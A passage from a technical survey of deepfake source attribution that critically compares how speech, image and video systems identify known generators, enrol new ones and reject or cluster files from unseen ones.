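and the system rejects images where it is low. The width $\sigma$ determines how far each known image's influence extends.

Unlike FakePCD's mean distance, this score can distinguish a file inside one of a generator's two clumps from a file halfway between them. With clumps at 0 and 2 on a line and $\sigma=0.5$, the density at 0 is almost four times the density at 1, because nearby examples count much more than distant ones.

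The paper reports perfect rejection, with an AUROC of 100 percent, on ten unseen generators. In that test, the attention module processed the known images but not the unseen ones. Giusti and colleagues call this setup a diagnostic and acknowledge that no working system could use it, because the system would have to know in advance which images are unseen. They still use the setup to compare Proto-LeakNet with other methods, and in further tests on real photographs and additional diffusion models.

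With attention on for all images, AUROC was 56.6 percent, little better than guessing. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of images from known generators, the system rejected only 8 percent of images from unseen ones. With attention off for all images, it rejected 9 percent. These rates were low although the unseen set included three versions of StyleGAN, which work quite differently from the text-to-image models used as known sources.

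The perfect score may therefore reflect the difference in processing rather than the difference in source. If switching off attention moves every embedding to another part of the space, the system will reject any image processed that way, whichever generator made it. Switching off attention for test images from known generators would check this. If the system rejects those as well, the 100 percent score is not evidence that it can recognize unseen generators.

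Proto-LeakNet's known sources form tight, well-separated clusters. On test images, the variance between clusters was 26.5 times the variance within them. When all images are processed the same way, most images from unseen generators evidently don't fall into the empty regions between clusters, where Giusti and colleagues argue they should.

The system is also less accurate than Raw-Patch Attribution at identifying the source of an image, though the two were tested on different data. It identified the right source for 82.6 percent of unaltered images from its ten known generators, and for 69.5 percent after three random alterations such as compression, cropping or blur. Its images are mostly portraits, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

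### Rejecting the family before naming the model

If related models are hard to tell apart, a system can identify the family first. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-stage approach on 24 image models from six families. It defines a family by its autoencoder, which most variants of a base model share.

The first stage passes an image through a family's autoencoder twice and measures how much each pass changes the image. An image from that family has already come out of the same decoder, so both passes change it by similar small amounts. An image from elsewhere changes a lot on the first pass, which pulls it toward what the autoencoder usually produces, and much less on the second. The score is the first change divided by the second, adjusted for how smooth the image is. Changes of 0.011 and 0.010 give a ratio of 1.1, while changes of 0.030 and 0.010 give a ratio of 3.

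Each family has its own threshold at the 97th percentile of scores from 100 calibration images, after smoothing. The system tests an image against all six families and labels it "unknown" unless exactly one accepts it. This rule can reject an image from a known family because a second family accepts it. The system found the right family for 92.25 percent of known images, although each threshold is set to accept about 97 percent of its own family's images. Double acceptances may account for much of the difference.

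The first stage rejected 93.7 percent of the images from unseen sources, which were half real photographs and half images from three other generators. It must therefore have rejected at least 87 percent of the generated images, even if it rejected every photograph. That is far above the 52 percent of Raw-Patch Attribution, but the test was easier in one important respect, because Wang and colleagues chose unseen generators whose autoencoders differ from those of all six families. This excludes cases like a new SDXL fine-tune.

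The second stage identifies the model within the family. It adds noise to the compressed image and has each candidate model predict what was added, or an equivalent quantity for newer models. After adjusting for differences between the models, it picks the one with the smallest error. Given the right family, it identified the right model 96.4 percent of the time, and both stages together succeeded for 89.1 percent of known images. The second stage takes between 1 and 87 seconds per image, depending on the family, compared with about 3 milliseconds for Raw-Patch Attribution. The second stage also needs access to the candidate models, which rules out closed ones such as Midjourney.

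The family name is more dependable than the model name. The first stage should correctly place a new SDXL fine-tune with the usual autoencoder in the SDXL family. The second stage has no "unknown" option, so it would then label the fine-tune as one of the four SDXL models in its list. Wang and colleagues describe rejecting unseen variants within a known family as a harder problem and leave it outside the scope of their system.

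## Adding a generator from a few stored examples in speech, images and video

Enrolment turns an unseen generator into a known source by storing samples of its output, or the average of their embeddings, for comparison with later files, without changing the encoder. In principle, new sources could be added this way to FakePCD's anchors and to the stored recordings in *TADA*, but the Proxy-Anchor system would first need a proxy for the new source.

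Papers on enrolment often call their setting "open-set", but the term covers three separate tasks. Suppose an encoder is trained on images from generators A to D, and the platform then enrols generator E with ten images but has no images from generator F.

1. Naming: when an image from E arrives, does the system answer "E"?
2. Verification: when someone claims that E made an image, does the system accept true claims and refuse false ones?
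3. Rejection: when an image from F arrives, does the system answer "unknown"?

Many papers call E an "unseen" generator because the encoder was not trained on its images. But once the platform stores images from E, E is a known source and only F is unseen. A system can be good at identifying E and still be unable to reject F, because a search for the most similar stored file always returns one. Without a threshold, the system attributes F's image to whichever generator made that file.

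### Verifying a claim about a recording

Verification comes from speaker recognition, where a system compares a caller's voice with recordings of the person the caller claims to be. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) applies the simplest form of verification to generators, with a system that decides whether two synthetic recordings came from the same model. An earlier formulation compared each recording with five references from the claimed model.

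Firc, Chhibber and colleagues (2025) built *STOPA*, a speech collection for testing this. They want databases of generator signatures that can grow like a virus scanner's, whereas a classifier with a fixed list needs retraining for every new generator. STOPA holds 699,000 recordings from 13 synthesis systems. In each system, an acoustic model produces a map of frequencies over time, and a vocoder turns it into audio. Three systems are used to train the encoder, five are enrolled, and five are never enrolled. The test has 31.49 million trials, each comparing one recording with one enrolled system. Half of the trials use recordings from the enrolled systems, and half use recordings from the five never enrolled.

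The fingerprint of an enrolled system is its reference point, the average embedding of some of its recordings. The verifier accepts a claim that a new recording came from a system if the cosine similarity between the recording's embedding and that system's fingerprint reaches a threshold. The verifier may use only the recording and the claimed system's fingerprint, so enrolling another system doesn't change the existing comparisons.

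Both papers on STOPA report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true claims as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing gives 50 percent. In the first tests, two encoders trained on STOPA's three training systems scored between 47 and 50 percent. A third, trained on another collection to tell real speech from synthetic, scored 39.15 percent when the false claims involved recordings from enrolled systems and 35.34 percent when they involved recordings from the other five. Firc and colleagues point out that speaker recognition encoders are trained on thousands of voices, while theirs were trained on only three generators.

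Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025), in *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, improved the encoder by starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled speech and adding six training systems from the other collection, for nine in all. Their loss adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a recording and its own class before comparing the classes, so training has to bring the recording closer to its class than correct classification requires. They also trained on blends of two recordings with correspondingly blended labels. Blending helped most, lowering the EER from 38.39 to 31.29 percent for enrolled systems and from 33.13 to 21.43 percent for the others.

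They then compared cosine scoring with small trained networks, using every available recording for the fingerprints.

| Scoring method | Trained on the enrolled recordings | EER, false claims about other enrolled systems | EER, false claims about systems never enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | 29.91% | 16.43% |
| Siamese network | No | 42.21% | 42.74% |
| Siamese network | Yes | 17.72% | 23.47% |
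| Small classifier | Yes | 13.11% | 21.57% |

With cosine scoring, the systems that were never enrolled look easier to handle than the enrolled ones. The gap must come from how the ten test systems were split, because the encoder had learned from none of them and a recording's score against a fingerprint is the same whether or not its own source is enrolled. Perhaps the five enrolled systems resemble one another more than they resemble the other five.

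The small classifier shows the opposite pattern, and here enrolment does matter. It was trained on the enrolled recordings with cross-entropy, and its score is the probability it assigns to the claimed system. This makes it better at separating the five systems it was trained on, but, like FakePCD's supervised classifier, it has no training signal for anything else. It also needs retraining whenever someone enrols a system, which defeats part of the purpose of enrolment.

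No single threshold achieves both error rates in a row of the table, because each rate uses its own threshold, chosen afterwards from the test results. Both columns use the same true claims. With cosine scoring, the threshold for the 16.43 percent error rate rejects 16.43 percent of true claims, compared with 29.91 percent at the other threshold. This more lenient threshold would accept more than 29.91 percent of the false claims about other enrolled systems.

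Chhibber and colleagues also varied the number of enrolled recordings, from one per system to all of them. More recordings gave lower error rates. Using the same sentences for every system made no notable difference, which suggests that the fingerprints depend little on what is said.

### From one claim to a whole library

A verification error rate applies to one claim, but rejection involves every enrolled source. The system can answer "unknown" only if the file fails against all of them. Let $p$ be the average chance that an enrolled source wrongly accepts a file from an unseen one, and let $N$ be the number of enrolled sources. If acceptances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

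$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

With $p=16.43$ percent and five sources, this is 59 percent. The true figure could range from 16 percent, if the same recordings pass every comparison, to 82 percent, if no recording passes more than one. A system with an EER of 16 percent may therefore reject fewer than 84 percent of recordings from unseen generators.

The chance of a false acceptance grows with the size of the library. With 100 enrolled sources and a false acceptance rate of 1 percent per claim, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 63 percent if errors are independent. At 0.1 percent per claim, it is about 10 percent. A large library therefore needs very strict thresholds, where the EER is a poor guide to performance.

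### Training on classes or on pairs

*The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an encoder for verification learns better from judging pairs of recordings, which is the verification task itself, or from ordinary classification. One kind of encoder learned to name the 24 generators in the training data, which came from MLAAD, and the other learned to predict whether two recordings came from the same generator. Both used the same pretrained speech network, the same training data and the same number of passes over it. The test then enrolled each generator with a single recording.

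The study reports the EER and the share of true claims accepted when only one in a thousand false claims is accepted. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | EER, MLAAD | True claims accepted, MLAAD | EER, STOPA | True claims accepted, STOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8.61% | 19.29% | 30.81% | 1.18% |
| Classification, 10-number embedding | 7.05% | 26.79% | 31.63% | 0.54% |
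| Pairs, random | 14.92% | 8.97% | 29.54% | 0.93% |
| Pairs, including related generators | 14.22% | 10.65% | 29.38% | 0.99% |
| Same, with the speech network also trained | 12.39% | 10.31% | 28.48% | 1.06% |

On MLAAD, classification had the lower EER and accepted about twice as many true claims at the strict threshold. Choosing harder pairs helped very little. In a version of the classification system whose speech network was also trained, enrolling five recordings instead of one lowered the EER from 7.99 to 5.50 percent. That test used the best match among the five recordings instead of their average.

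Pair training moved the average scores of true and false claims further apart, but it also spread the scores out more, which can make errors more common. In an invented example where both kinds of score follow bell curves with a spread of 1 and averages 3 apart, the EER is 6.7 percent and the strict threshold accepts 46 percent of true claims. If the averages are 4 apart but the spread is 2, the EER rises to 15.9 percent and the accepted share falls to 14 percent.

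Firc and colleagues also found that about 13 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the embeddings after pair training, compared with about 121 after classification training. A classification encoder limited to ten numbers did at least as well on MLAAD as the full one, so having few directions isn't harmful in itself. They conclude that pair training keeps the wrong directions and loses the subtle differences between related generators.

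The evidence for that last step is mixed, because errors rose for one pair of closely related generators and fell for another. At the strict threshold, false acceptances between the speech model Bark and a version trained on several datasets rose from 480 with classification to 1,269 with one kind of pair training. Between the smaller Bark and the same multi-dataset version, they fell from 549 to 113. Every system accepts the same total share of false claims at its threshold, so more errors on one pair of generators always mean fewer on others.

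In a further experiment relevant to enrolment in general, the researchers trained two-way classifiers to separate particular pairs of generators. Those with the same architecture and training data, such as the large and small versions of Parler, were indistinguishable, with an EER of 49 percent. The smaller Bark and the multi-dataset version, trained on different data, were easy to separate, with an EER of 2 percent. The features therefore depend strongly on the training recordings, including their voices and sound quality, and much less on the network trained on them. This may explain the collapse on STOPA, where every system had been trained on the same speech corpus, so an encoder that relies on differences between corpora would have few to use.

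Given the study's results, classification is the sensible starting point for building a library of speech generators, even when the finished system will only compare embeddings. The study did not test supervised contrastive or proxy-based losses, so its results are not evidence against FakePCD's training or the Proxy-Anchor system. Its strict thresholds are close to what a library of 100 sources needs. At those thresholds, the better method accepted between a fifth and a quarter of true claims on familiar data and about 1% on STOPA.

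### More generators than anyone could collect

Simulated sources might help if encoders need many training sources to handle new ones. *One for All* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains an image encoder without any images from real generators. A network compresses a real photograph and rebuilds it through a decoder whose structure changes at random. The method of enlarging the image, the number of layers, and the order of operations within each layer all vary, which allows about 1.65 trillion architectures. Each decoder counts as one source, and the encoder learns through supervised contrastive training to group photographs rebuilt by the same decoder.

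The verification task is explicitly defined for models absent from training. The encoder had to judge whether two images came from the same real generator, and it reached an AUROC of 94.05 percent on one benchmark and 83.05 percent on another, where the earlier method used for comparison was close to guessing. This is good evidence that traces learned from artificial decoders carry over to real ones.

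Fei and colleagues test rejection separately, with an added output stage for attribution to a list of known generators fixed in advance. They report areas under the OSCR curve of 85.08 and 88.48 percent. These results don't show how well the system rejects unseen generators after someone has enrolled new ones from a few images.

### Searching a library of images

LIDA, the system in *Attribution as Retrieval*, gives a new image the label of the most similar image in its database. Before the comparison, it removes most of the image's content. Each colour value, from 0 to 255, has eight binary digits, and LIDA uses only the last three. If all three are zero, as in any multiple of eight, the value becomes 0. Otherwise it becomes 255. Values of 200 and 201, which look identical to a viewer, therefore become 0 and 255. The resulting noise pattern goes into a ResNet-50 network pretrained to recognise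 objects from such patterns in real photographs.

With one, five and ten stored images per source, LIDA correctly identified the source of 40.4, 54.1 and 54.0 percent of images on GenImage, which has eight generators and a class of real images. On WildFake, which has ten groups of generators and a class of real images, the figures were 50.6, 55.4 and 62.3 percent. Guessing would give 11 percent on GenImage and 9 percent on WildFake.

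On GenImage, where accuracy plateaus, results differ widely between generators. With ten stored images, LIDA recognised 98.5 percent of images from BigGAN but only 13.1 percent from Wukong, 23.6 percent from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50.3 percent from version 1.5. The last three models share the same backbone, and their average of 29 percent is slightly below the 33 percent expected from always recognising the trio and then guessing among its members. Storing more images can't help much if the embeddings of two sources overlap. When all six diffusion models other than Midjourney were counted as one source, accuracy with ten images per source rose to 88.7 percent.

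LIDA also departs from pure enrolment. After someone registers new images, it trains the encoder on them for 100 passes, together with an equal number of real images. This takes little time compared with the pretraining, but it changes the embeddings of every source in the library. In the paper's own comparison, this step raised mean average precision from 49.6 to 61.5 percent with one stored image per source. Mean average precision measures how high the right source ranks in the search results.

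The only threshold in the paper separates real images from generated ones. In a test without any stored generators, LIDA compares each image with the average embedding of real photographs and classifies it as generated if the similarity is below 0.85, a value chosen by hand. An image from an unregistered generator may be correctly recognised as generated, but the search then has to attribute it to a registered one. The experiments leave no generator unregistered, so the size of this error is unknown.

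### Searching a library of videos

*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video without retraining. The system works in four steps.

1. It converts each frame to new colour axes, chosen to follow the direction in which the frame's fine detail varies most.
2. It rounds the colour values to multiples of several small step sizes and keeps the average of what rounding removed. With a step of 1.2, for instance, a value of 100.7 becomes 100.8 and leaves −0.1.
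3. It adds the change in these remainders from one frame to the next, along with a faint copy of the original frame. The weights are 0.6 for the remainders, 0.3 for the changes and 0.1 for the frame.
4. It passes the result to R3D-18, a network trained to recognise human actions, and finds the stored video with the highest cosine similarity.

The network learns nothing about generators, so enrolling a source only requires running its videos through these steps. Preparing a library with 100 videos per source took 11 minutes. The system still depends on tuning, because the chosen weights and step sizes are those that scored best on the same benchmark.

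That benchmark, GenVidBench, contains eight generators and real video. The table puts its results beside LIDA's.

| System and collection | 1 stored example per source | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA, GenImage (9 sources) | 40.4% | 54.1% | 54.0% | – |
| LIDA, WildFake (11 sources) | 50.6% | 55.4% | 62.3% | – |
| Video search, GenVidBench (9 sources) | 32.8% | – | 68.0% | 84.6% |

Most of the video system's advantage comes from the preprocessing. The same action-recognition network reached only 28.6 percent accuracy on ordinary frames with one stored video per source, and 50.9 percent with 100. The "Rank-1 accuracy of 20.5%" in the abstract is actually the system's lead over the next-best method with 100 videos. Compression lowered the system's accuracy from 84.6 percent to between 71 and 73 percent, and cropping away half of the frame lowered it to 67.8 percent.

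The system has no threshold for unregistered generators, and the experiments register all eight generators. Cheng and colleagues suggest that real videos tend to stay dissimilar to the stored fingerprints. If so, distance could separate registered generators from everything else. But even with 100 real videos in the library, the system identified only 60.5 percent of real videos as real and attributed the rest to generators. Real footage varies so much that 100 examples may not cover it, and an unregistered generator would have no examples in the library.

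Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, pretrain a video network to tell real from generated footage, then train it to label each video as real or as the output of one of 19 generators, using 0.5 percent of the labelled data, roughly 8,000 videos. Accuracy was 94.99 percent, compared with 97.41 percent with all the data. Adding a generator requires further training, so the result concerns how much labelled data training needs rather than enrolment.

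Kundu and colleagues address rejection only with a two-dimensional plot, in which some generators absent from training form their own clusters. This is promising, but they do not set a rejection threshold or report how many videos it would reject. Their system can also be trained to identify the development team or the underlying version of Stable Diffusion instead of the exact generator.

### How many examples are enough

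*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* shows most clearly how well generators can be named after enrolment, because every generator in its tests was absent from the encoder's training. Its OmniFake dataset contains 1.17 million images from 45 generators. It excludes fine-tunes, so the generators have distinct base models. The researchers randomly divided the generators into three groups of 15, trained the encoder on two groups and tested it on the third, repeating this for each group.

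The encoder, OmniDFA, processes each image in two branches. One takes a shrunken version of the whole picture, and the other takes a full-resolution crop, which keeps the fine detail lost in shrinking. A small network combines the two into an embedding of 128 numbers, and most of the training uses the supervised contrastive loss.

Each test run draws five of the 15 new generators and ten images from each. The system averages each generator's ten embeddings and assigns each further image to the generator with the nearest average. Over 10,000 runs, it identified the right generator 75.34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With all 15 generators enrolled, accuracy was 53.54 percent, compared with 7 percent for guessing.

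These two figures imply that the errors are concentrated on certain images or certain groups of similar generators. If every image had the same independent chance of being closer to its own generator than to any one competitor, 75.34 percent accuracy with four competitors would imply a chance of about 93 percent against each competitor. Accuracy with fourteen competitors would then be 37 percent, but the actual figure is much higher. Accuracy still falls as the library grows, and 15 sources is a small library.

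Accuracy rises quickly between one and ten stored images and then slowly up to 200. The arithmetic of averages explains this shape. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance of a generator's images from its true centre. An average of $K$ independent images misses that centre by $\sigma^2/K$ in squared distance, so a new image from the same generator lies at an expected squared distance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)$$

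from the stored average. This is $2\sigma^2$ with one image, $1.1\sigma^2$ with ten and $1.005\sigma^2$ with 200. Ten images already remove 90 percent of the error that comes from having few examples. What remains is the variation among the generator's own images and the overlap between generators, and only a better encoder can reduce those.

The encoder matters at least as much as the number of examples. Existing attribution networks, trained on few generators, did poorly on the new ones. A detector trained on thousands of generators did better, although it had learned only to tell real from generated images. Like the speech results, this suggests that successful enrolment depends on variety in training.

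OmniDFA has a rejection rule, but real photography is the only known source it covers. During training, OmniDFA pulls real images toward a learned centre and measures their angles from it. The threshold is $Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of those angles, and any image beyond it counts as generated. The first release of the study reported that the rule accepted about 94 percent of real images and rejected about 97 percent of those from generators absent from training. But the encoder had learned from more than a million real images, far more than ten examples. The enrolled generators have no such threshold, so an image from a sixteenth generator would still get one of the 15 names.

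### Setting a threshold for a growing library

A threshold set from known files could turn any of these searches into an open-set system, but enrolling new sources makes the threshold harder to keep calibrated. With a nearest-example rule, a newly stored file can only reduce a later file's distance to its nearest match. If the threshold stays fixed, the system accepts more files of every kind after each enrolment and recall on unseen generators can only fall, so a library calibrated with 20 sources needs recalibrating when it has 200.

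Unequal numbers of examples cause a second problem. By the formula above, a file lies about $1.41\sigma$ from its source's average if that source has one stored image and about $1.05\sigma$ if it has ten. A threshold of $1.2\sigma$ would suit the second source but reject most genuine files from the first. Dividing the squared distance by $1+1/K$ would put both on the same scale, provided their images vary equally. In a nearest-example search, a source with 100 stored files has 100 chances to supply the closest match, so files from sources with only one will tend to be wrongly matched to it. The retrieval studies avoid this by storing the same number of examples for every source, but a real library would rarely have equal numbers.

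The new source also needs calibration files beyond those in the library. Ten images are too few to set a separate 95 percent threshold, so a generator enrolled from that many has to use a pooled one.

OmniFake could be used to test rejection directly, without further training. One could enrol ten of its 15 held-out generators, set the threshold on separate images from those ten, and count how many images from the other five the system rejects. Repeating this with one, ten and 200 stored images per generator would show whether more examples improve rejection as well as naming. They may not, because a more accurate average for an enrolled generator doesn't move an unseen generator's images any farther from it.

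## What happens to rejected files: grouping them into new sources

The files a platform rejects as "unknown" may come from one new generator, from several, or from known generators whose files the threshold wrongly rejected. Livne et al. and Qu et al. removed every file from known generators before clustering the output of unseen ones. In *Face-trace*, Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026) clustered the files a threshold rejected, including those rejected by mistake.

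The main dataset, WILD, contains 1,000 synthetic faces from each of 20 generators. Ten generators are known sources, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney and SDXL. The other ten are unseen and include three versions of StyleGAN, DALL·E 1 and Stable Cascade. The system has four steps.

1. It shrinks an image to 224 pixels and passes it through I-JEPA, a network pretrained to predict the embedding of an image's hidden parts from the visible ones. I-JEPA stays frozen and outputs 1,280 numbers.
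2. A small network, trained with cross-entropy on 5,000 labelled images, condenses these to 512 numbers and computes one output per known generator.
3. The system turns the outputs into a single number, the energy, and rejects the image if the energy exceeds a threshold.
4. It combines the 512 numbers of each rejected image with a second description of the image and clusters the results.

Without rejection, the classifier identified the correct generator for 96.73 percent of images from known sources. Two other pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv3, did slightly better in the same role, at 98.33 and 97.60 percent.

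### Energy in place of probability

For outputs $l_1,\dots,l_K$, the energy is

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\,l_k/T},$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1 in Face-trace. Outputs of 1, 0, 4 and 0 give an energy of −4.08. Outputs of −9, −10, −6 and −10 give 5.92, although softmax assigns the top source 92 percent in both cases. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), who proposed the score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a real pair of this kind. A familiar and an unfamiliar image had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

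Energy can also be misleading when a file resembles several known sources at once, as Klein and colleagues found with speech. Outputs of 4, 4, 0 and 0 give a top probability of only 49 percent, but their energy is −4.71, lower than the −4.08 of an image that clearly matches one source.

Infantino and colleagues set the threshold at the energy that 5 percent of 2,000 validation images exceeded, all of them from known generators. On test images, it accepted 94.53 percent of those from known generators, close to the 95 percent it was calibrated for, but rejected only 47.97 percent of those from unseen generators. The reported balanced accuracy of 71.25 percent is the average of these two rates.

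The choice of score made little difference. The highest softmax probability rejected 44.06 percent of unseen images at almost the same acceptance rate, and its AUROC was 0.885, compared with 0.886 for energy. Chen and colleagues found a similarly small difference on 29 unseen image models. Averaged over sets of eight unaltered images, energy had an AUROC of 0.80 and the softmax score had 0.77.

Liu and colleagues gained far more by using energy during training. They fine-tuned an object classifier to give low energy to known images and high energy to a large collection of unrelated ones. With the classifier accepting 95 percent of known images, the share of unfamiliar images it accepted fell from 33.0 to 3.3 percent. Face-trace uses energy only as a score and trains only on images from known sources.

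### A description fitted to each image

The embedding that Face-trace uses to reject files is almost useless for grouping them by generator. When Infantino and colleagues clustered all images from the ten unseen generators using only the classifier's 512-number embedding, they got two clusters with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.00. The ARI measures how well two groupings agree about which pairs of files belong together, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Cross-entropy training keeps the features that separate the known generators and can discard others that would separate new ones.

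They therefore added Forensic Self-Descriptions, the method with which Nguyen and colleagues had outperformed the Drexel system of 2023. It begins with eight filters learned from real photographs only. Filter $k$ predicts each pixel of a greyscale image $I$ from its neighbours in an 11-by-11 window, leaving out the pixel itself. The residual is what the prediction misses:

$$r_k(x,y)=I(x,y)-\sum_{(i,j)\neq(0,0)}w_k(i,j)\,I(x+i,y+j).$$

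If a pixel has the value 100 and the filter predicts 103, the residual is −3. Training minimizes the squared residuals and penalizes filters that resemble one another, because eight copies of the best filter would give no more information than one.

The next step fits eight more filters of the same size from scratch for each image. They predict each residual from the residuals around it, at full, half and quarter resolution. Their 960 coefficients, 120 per filter, are the image's description and record how the residuals depend on one another. For example, a decoder that enlarges a coarse grid might make residuals two pixels apart resemble each other, which would raise the coefficient for that spacing. At the nine seconds per image that Nguyen and colleagues measured, describing the roughly 5,000 images that Face-trace rejected would take more than 12 hours.

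The descriptions also come with their own rule for open-set attribution. For each known source $S$, Nguyen and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to the descriptions $\Phi$ of its images,

$$p(\Phi\mid S)=\sum_i\pi_i\,\mathcal N(\Phi;\mu_i,\Sigma_i),$$

where $\pi_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the weight, centre and spread of each cluster. The system picks the source with the highest likelihood and answers "unknown" if that likelihood is too low. Besides the OSCR area of 0.913, Nguyen and colleagues report 0.933 for a similar area that measures correct rejection alone. The test fixes no threshold.

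The same laboratory's next paper, *Autonomous and Self-Adapting System for Synthetic Media Detection and Attribution* (Azizpour, Nguyen and Stamm, 2025), reports much lower scores for the plain descriptions, with areas under the curve of 0.560 for OSCR and 0.595 for correct rejection. The known sources were apparently real photographs and three versions of StyleGAN. Training an extra embedding on top of the descriptions raised both areas to only 0.642, so the earlier paper's result depends heavily on which generators are known and which are unseen.

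### Ten clusters for ten generators

Face-trace reduces the classifier's numbers and the description to 64 numbers each, joins them, and compresses the result further. It then applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups files in dense regions, labels isolated files as noise, and does not require the number of clusters in advance. On the rejected images, this produced ten clusters with an ARI of 0.81 and a purity of 87.74 percent. Purity is the share of clustered files that come from the most common source in their cluster.

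The number of clusters is right only because two errors cancel out. DALL·E 1 fell into two clusters, while Nvidia's Sana and Tencent's Hunyuan shared one. The merger lowers the purity score but the split does not, so 100 clusters of one file each would score 100 percent. Infantino and colleagues also leave the noise files out of these scores and do not report how many there were.

The results also depend on HDBSCAN's settings. In a test on all images from the ten unseen generators, four settings produced between 6 and 11 clusters, with an ARI between 0.46 and 0.80. Infantino and colleagues justify their default by its scores on these same generators. A user facing new generators would have no labels to choose settings this way, which is also a problem with FakePCD's percentile.

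The descriptions contributed most of the information. Clustering on them alone gave an ARI of 0.66, and adding the classifier's numbers, which were useless by themselves, raised it to 0.87. But clustering can fail even when the descriptions are good. *EchoTrace* (Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato, 2026) tested the descriptions on the same ten generators in sets of 100 images. Each image's closest match came from the same generator 93 percent of the time, yet the clustering found only about three groups and had an ARI of 0.30. With about ten images per generator instead of hundreds, the gaps between groups may be too hard to find.

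### A buffer for images that match nothing

Rejected files arrive over time, so Face-trace also has an incremental version. It starts with groups for seven of the unseen generators, and the other three (StyleGAN, DeepAI and Hunyuan) appear later. The system measures how far a rejected image lies from each group with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x,S_q)=\sqrt{(\psi(x)-\mu_q)^{\top}\Sigma_q^{-1}(\psi(x)-\mu_q)},$$

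where $\psi(x)$ is the image's combined embedding of 128 numbers and $\mu_q$ and $\Sigma_q$ are the centre and spread of group $q$. A deviation counts for more in directions where the group's members vary little. Each group's radius comes from the 0.95 quantile of its members' distances and a margin of 0.95, which presumably shrinks it a little.

Suppose an image from StyleGAN has an energy of −2.0, above an invented threshold of −2.6, so the system rejects it. The nearest group, StyleGAN2's, has a radius of 11, but the image is 14 away, so it goes into the buffer. Once the buffer holds 700 images, HDBSCAN finds one group of 320, all from Hunyuan, and another of 240 that includes the StyleGAN image. The system accepts a new group only if it has at least 300 members and its dispersion, a measure of scatter, is below 26. The Hunyuan group meets both conditions. The second group is too small,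 so the StyleGAN image stays in the buffer with 379 others.

By the time the buffer is full again, the StyleGAN group has grown to 330 images with a dispersion of 22. The system accepts the group, labels it "unknown 9" and gives it a radius, so that later StyleGAN images can be assigned to it as they arrive. The system drops any image that stays unassigned through more than four rounds of clustering.

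Under the size rule, a new generator must supply 43 percent of a 700-image buffer to qualify. If three new generators each supplied a third, none would qualify in the first round. All three qualified in the test, so either their images arrived unevenly or the buffer kept growing after a failed round. Infantino and colleagues acknowledge that arrival order can change which clusters form, and leave studying this effect to future work.

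Like any threshold set on training files, the radius also rejects more new files from the same source than "0.95" suggests, and the effect grows with the number of dimensions. If 300 members follow a bell curve in 128 dimensions and the spread is estimated directly from them, their squared distances average about 128, while those of new files from the same source average about 226. Face-trace evidently does better than this extreme case, since 80 percent of the rejected images from the seven established generators matched a group on arrival.

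The table shows where the rejected images ended up. The paper gives only percentages, but these counts reproduce all of them.

| Rejected images from | Total | Matched on arrival | Grouped later | Never grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new generators | 1,587 | 184 | 1,157 | 246 |
| Seven established generators | 155 | 124 | 28 | 3 |
| Ten known generators | 164 | 9 | 0 | 155 |
| All | 1,906 | 317 | 1,185 | 404 |

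The system left 404 images (21 percent) ungrouped. They were probably all still in the buffer, because the paper shows three rounds of clustering and images drop out only after more than four. The system was right to leave 155 of them ungrouped, since they came from known generators. It also left 14 percent of the images from unseen generators ungrouped.

The three new groups had purities of 94.95 percent (StyleGAN), 97.34 percent (DeepAI) and 99.79 percent (Hunyuan). The final purity of 99.23 percent covers all ten groups, including the original seven, which had a purity of 99.51 percent at the start.

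### Why purity stays high when rejection is weak

Purity counts only images that reach a group, so it excludes images from new generators that the system wrongly accepts. If all 3,000 images from the three new generators were tested against the energy threshold, the system accepted 1,413 of them and attributed them to known generators, which is its largest error. Another 246 never joined a group and 56 joined the wrong one, which leaves 1,285, or 43 percent, in the right group.

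Images from known generators can lower it, but the test contained few of them. The threshold wrongly rejected 164, about 16 per generator, which is too few to form a group of 300. On a platform where images from unseen generators are rare, most rejected images would come from known ones, and a known generator with unusually high energies could produce enough of them to form a "new" group by itself.

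Purity can also stay high when the system fails to find a new generator. Infantino and colleagues repeated the incremental test with other choices of new generators. In one run the system found two of three, with a final purity of 98.31 percent. In another it found three of four, with a purity of 99.57 percent, higher than in the main test.

Discovering a generator does not improve the rejection of its later images either, because Face-trace compares an image with the discovered groups only after the energy threshold has rejected it. Infantino and colleagues held back 50 images from each of the seven established generators, but only 155 of these 350 images appear in the stream of rejected images. The system evidently attributed the other 195 to known generators, even though it already had groups for their true sources.

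Azizpour and colleagues avoid this by turning each discovered group into a known source. Their system also collects rejected images in a buffer and clusters them. If the largest cluster is big enough, the system retrains the embedding and the mixture models with that cluster as an additional source. It keeps the update only if the retrained version detects and attributes the old sources as well as before and recognises the new one well enough. This check helps prevent the system from treating unusual images from a known generator as a new source.

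They introduced eight new generators one after another. At the end, the system attributed 83.0 percent of images correctly, compared with 49.9 percent without the check. The Drexel system, which cannot add sources by itself, reached 33.0 percent. But the rejected pile never contained images from more than one new generator at a time, so this was an easier grouping task than Face-trace's. Even so, when they introduced each generator separately without the check, accuracy on the new one ranged from 94.0 percent for Midjourney 6 to 49.6 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They explain the low results by images from known sources that ended up in the new cluster.

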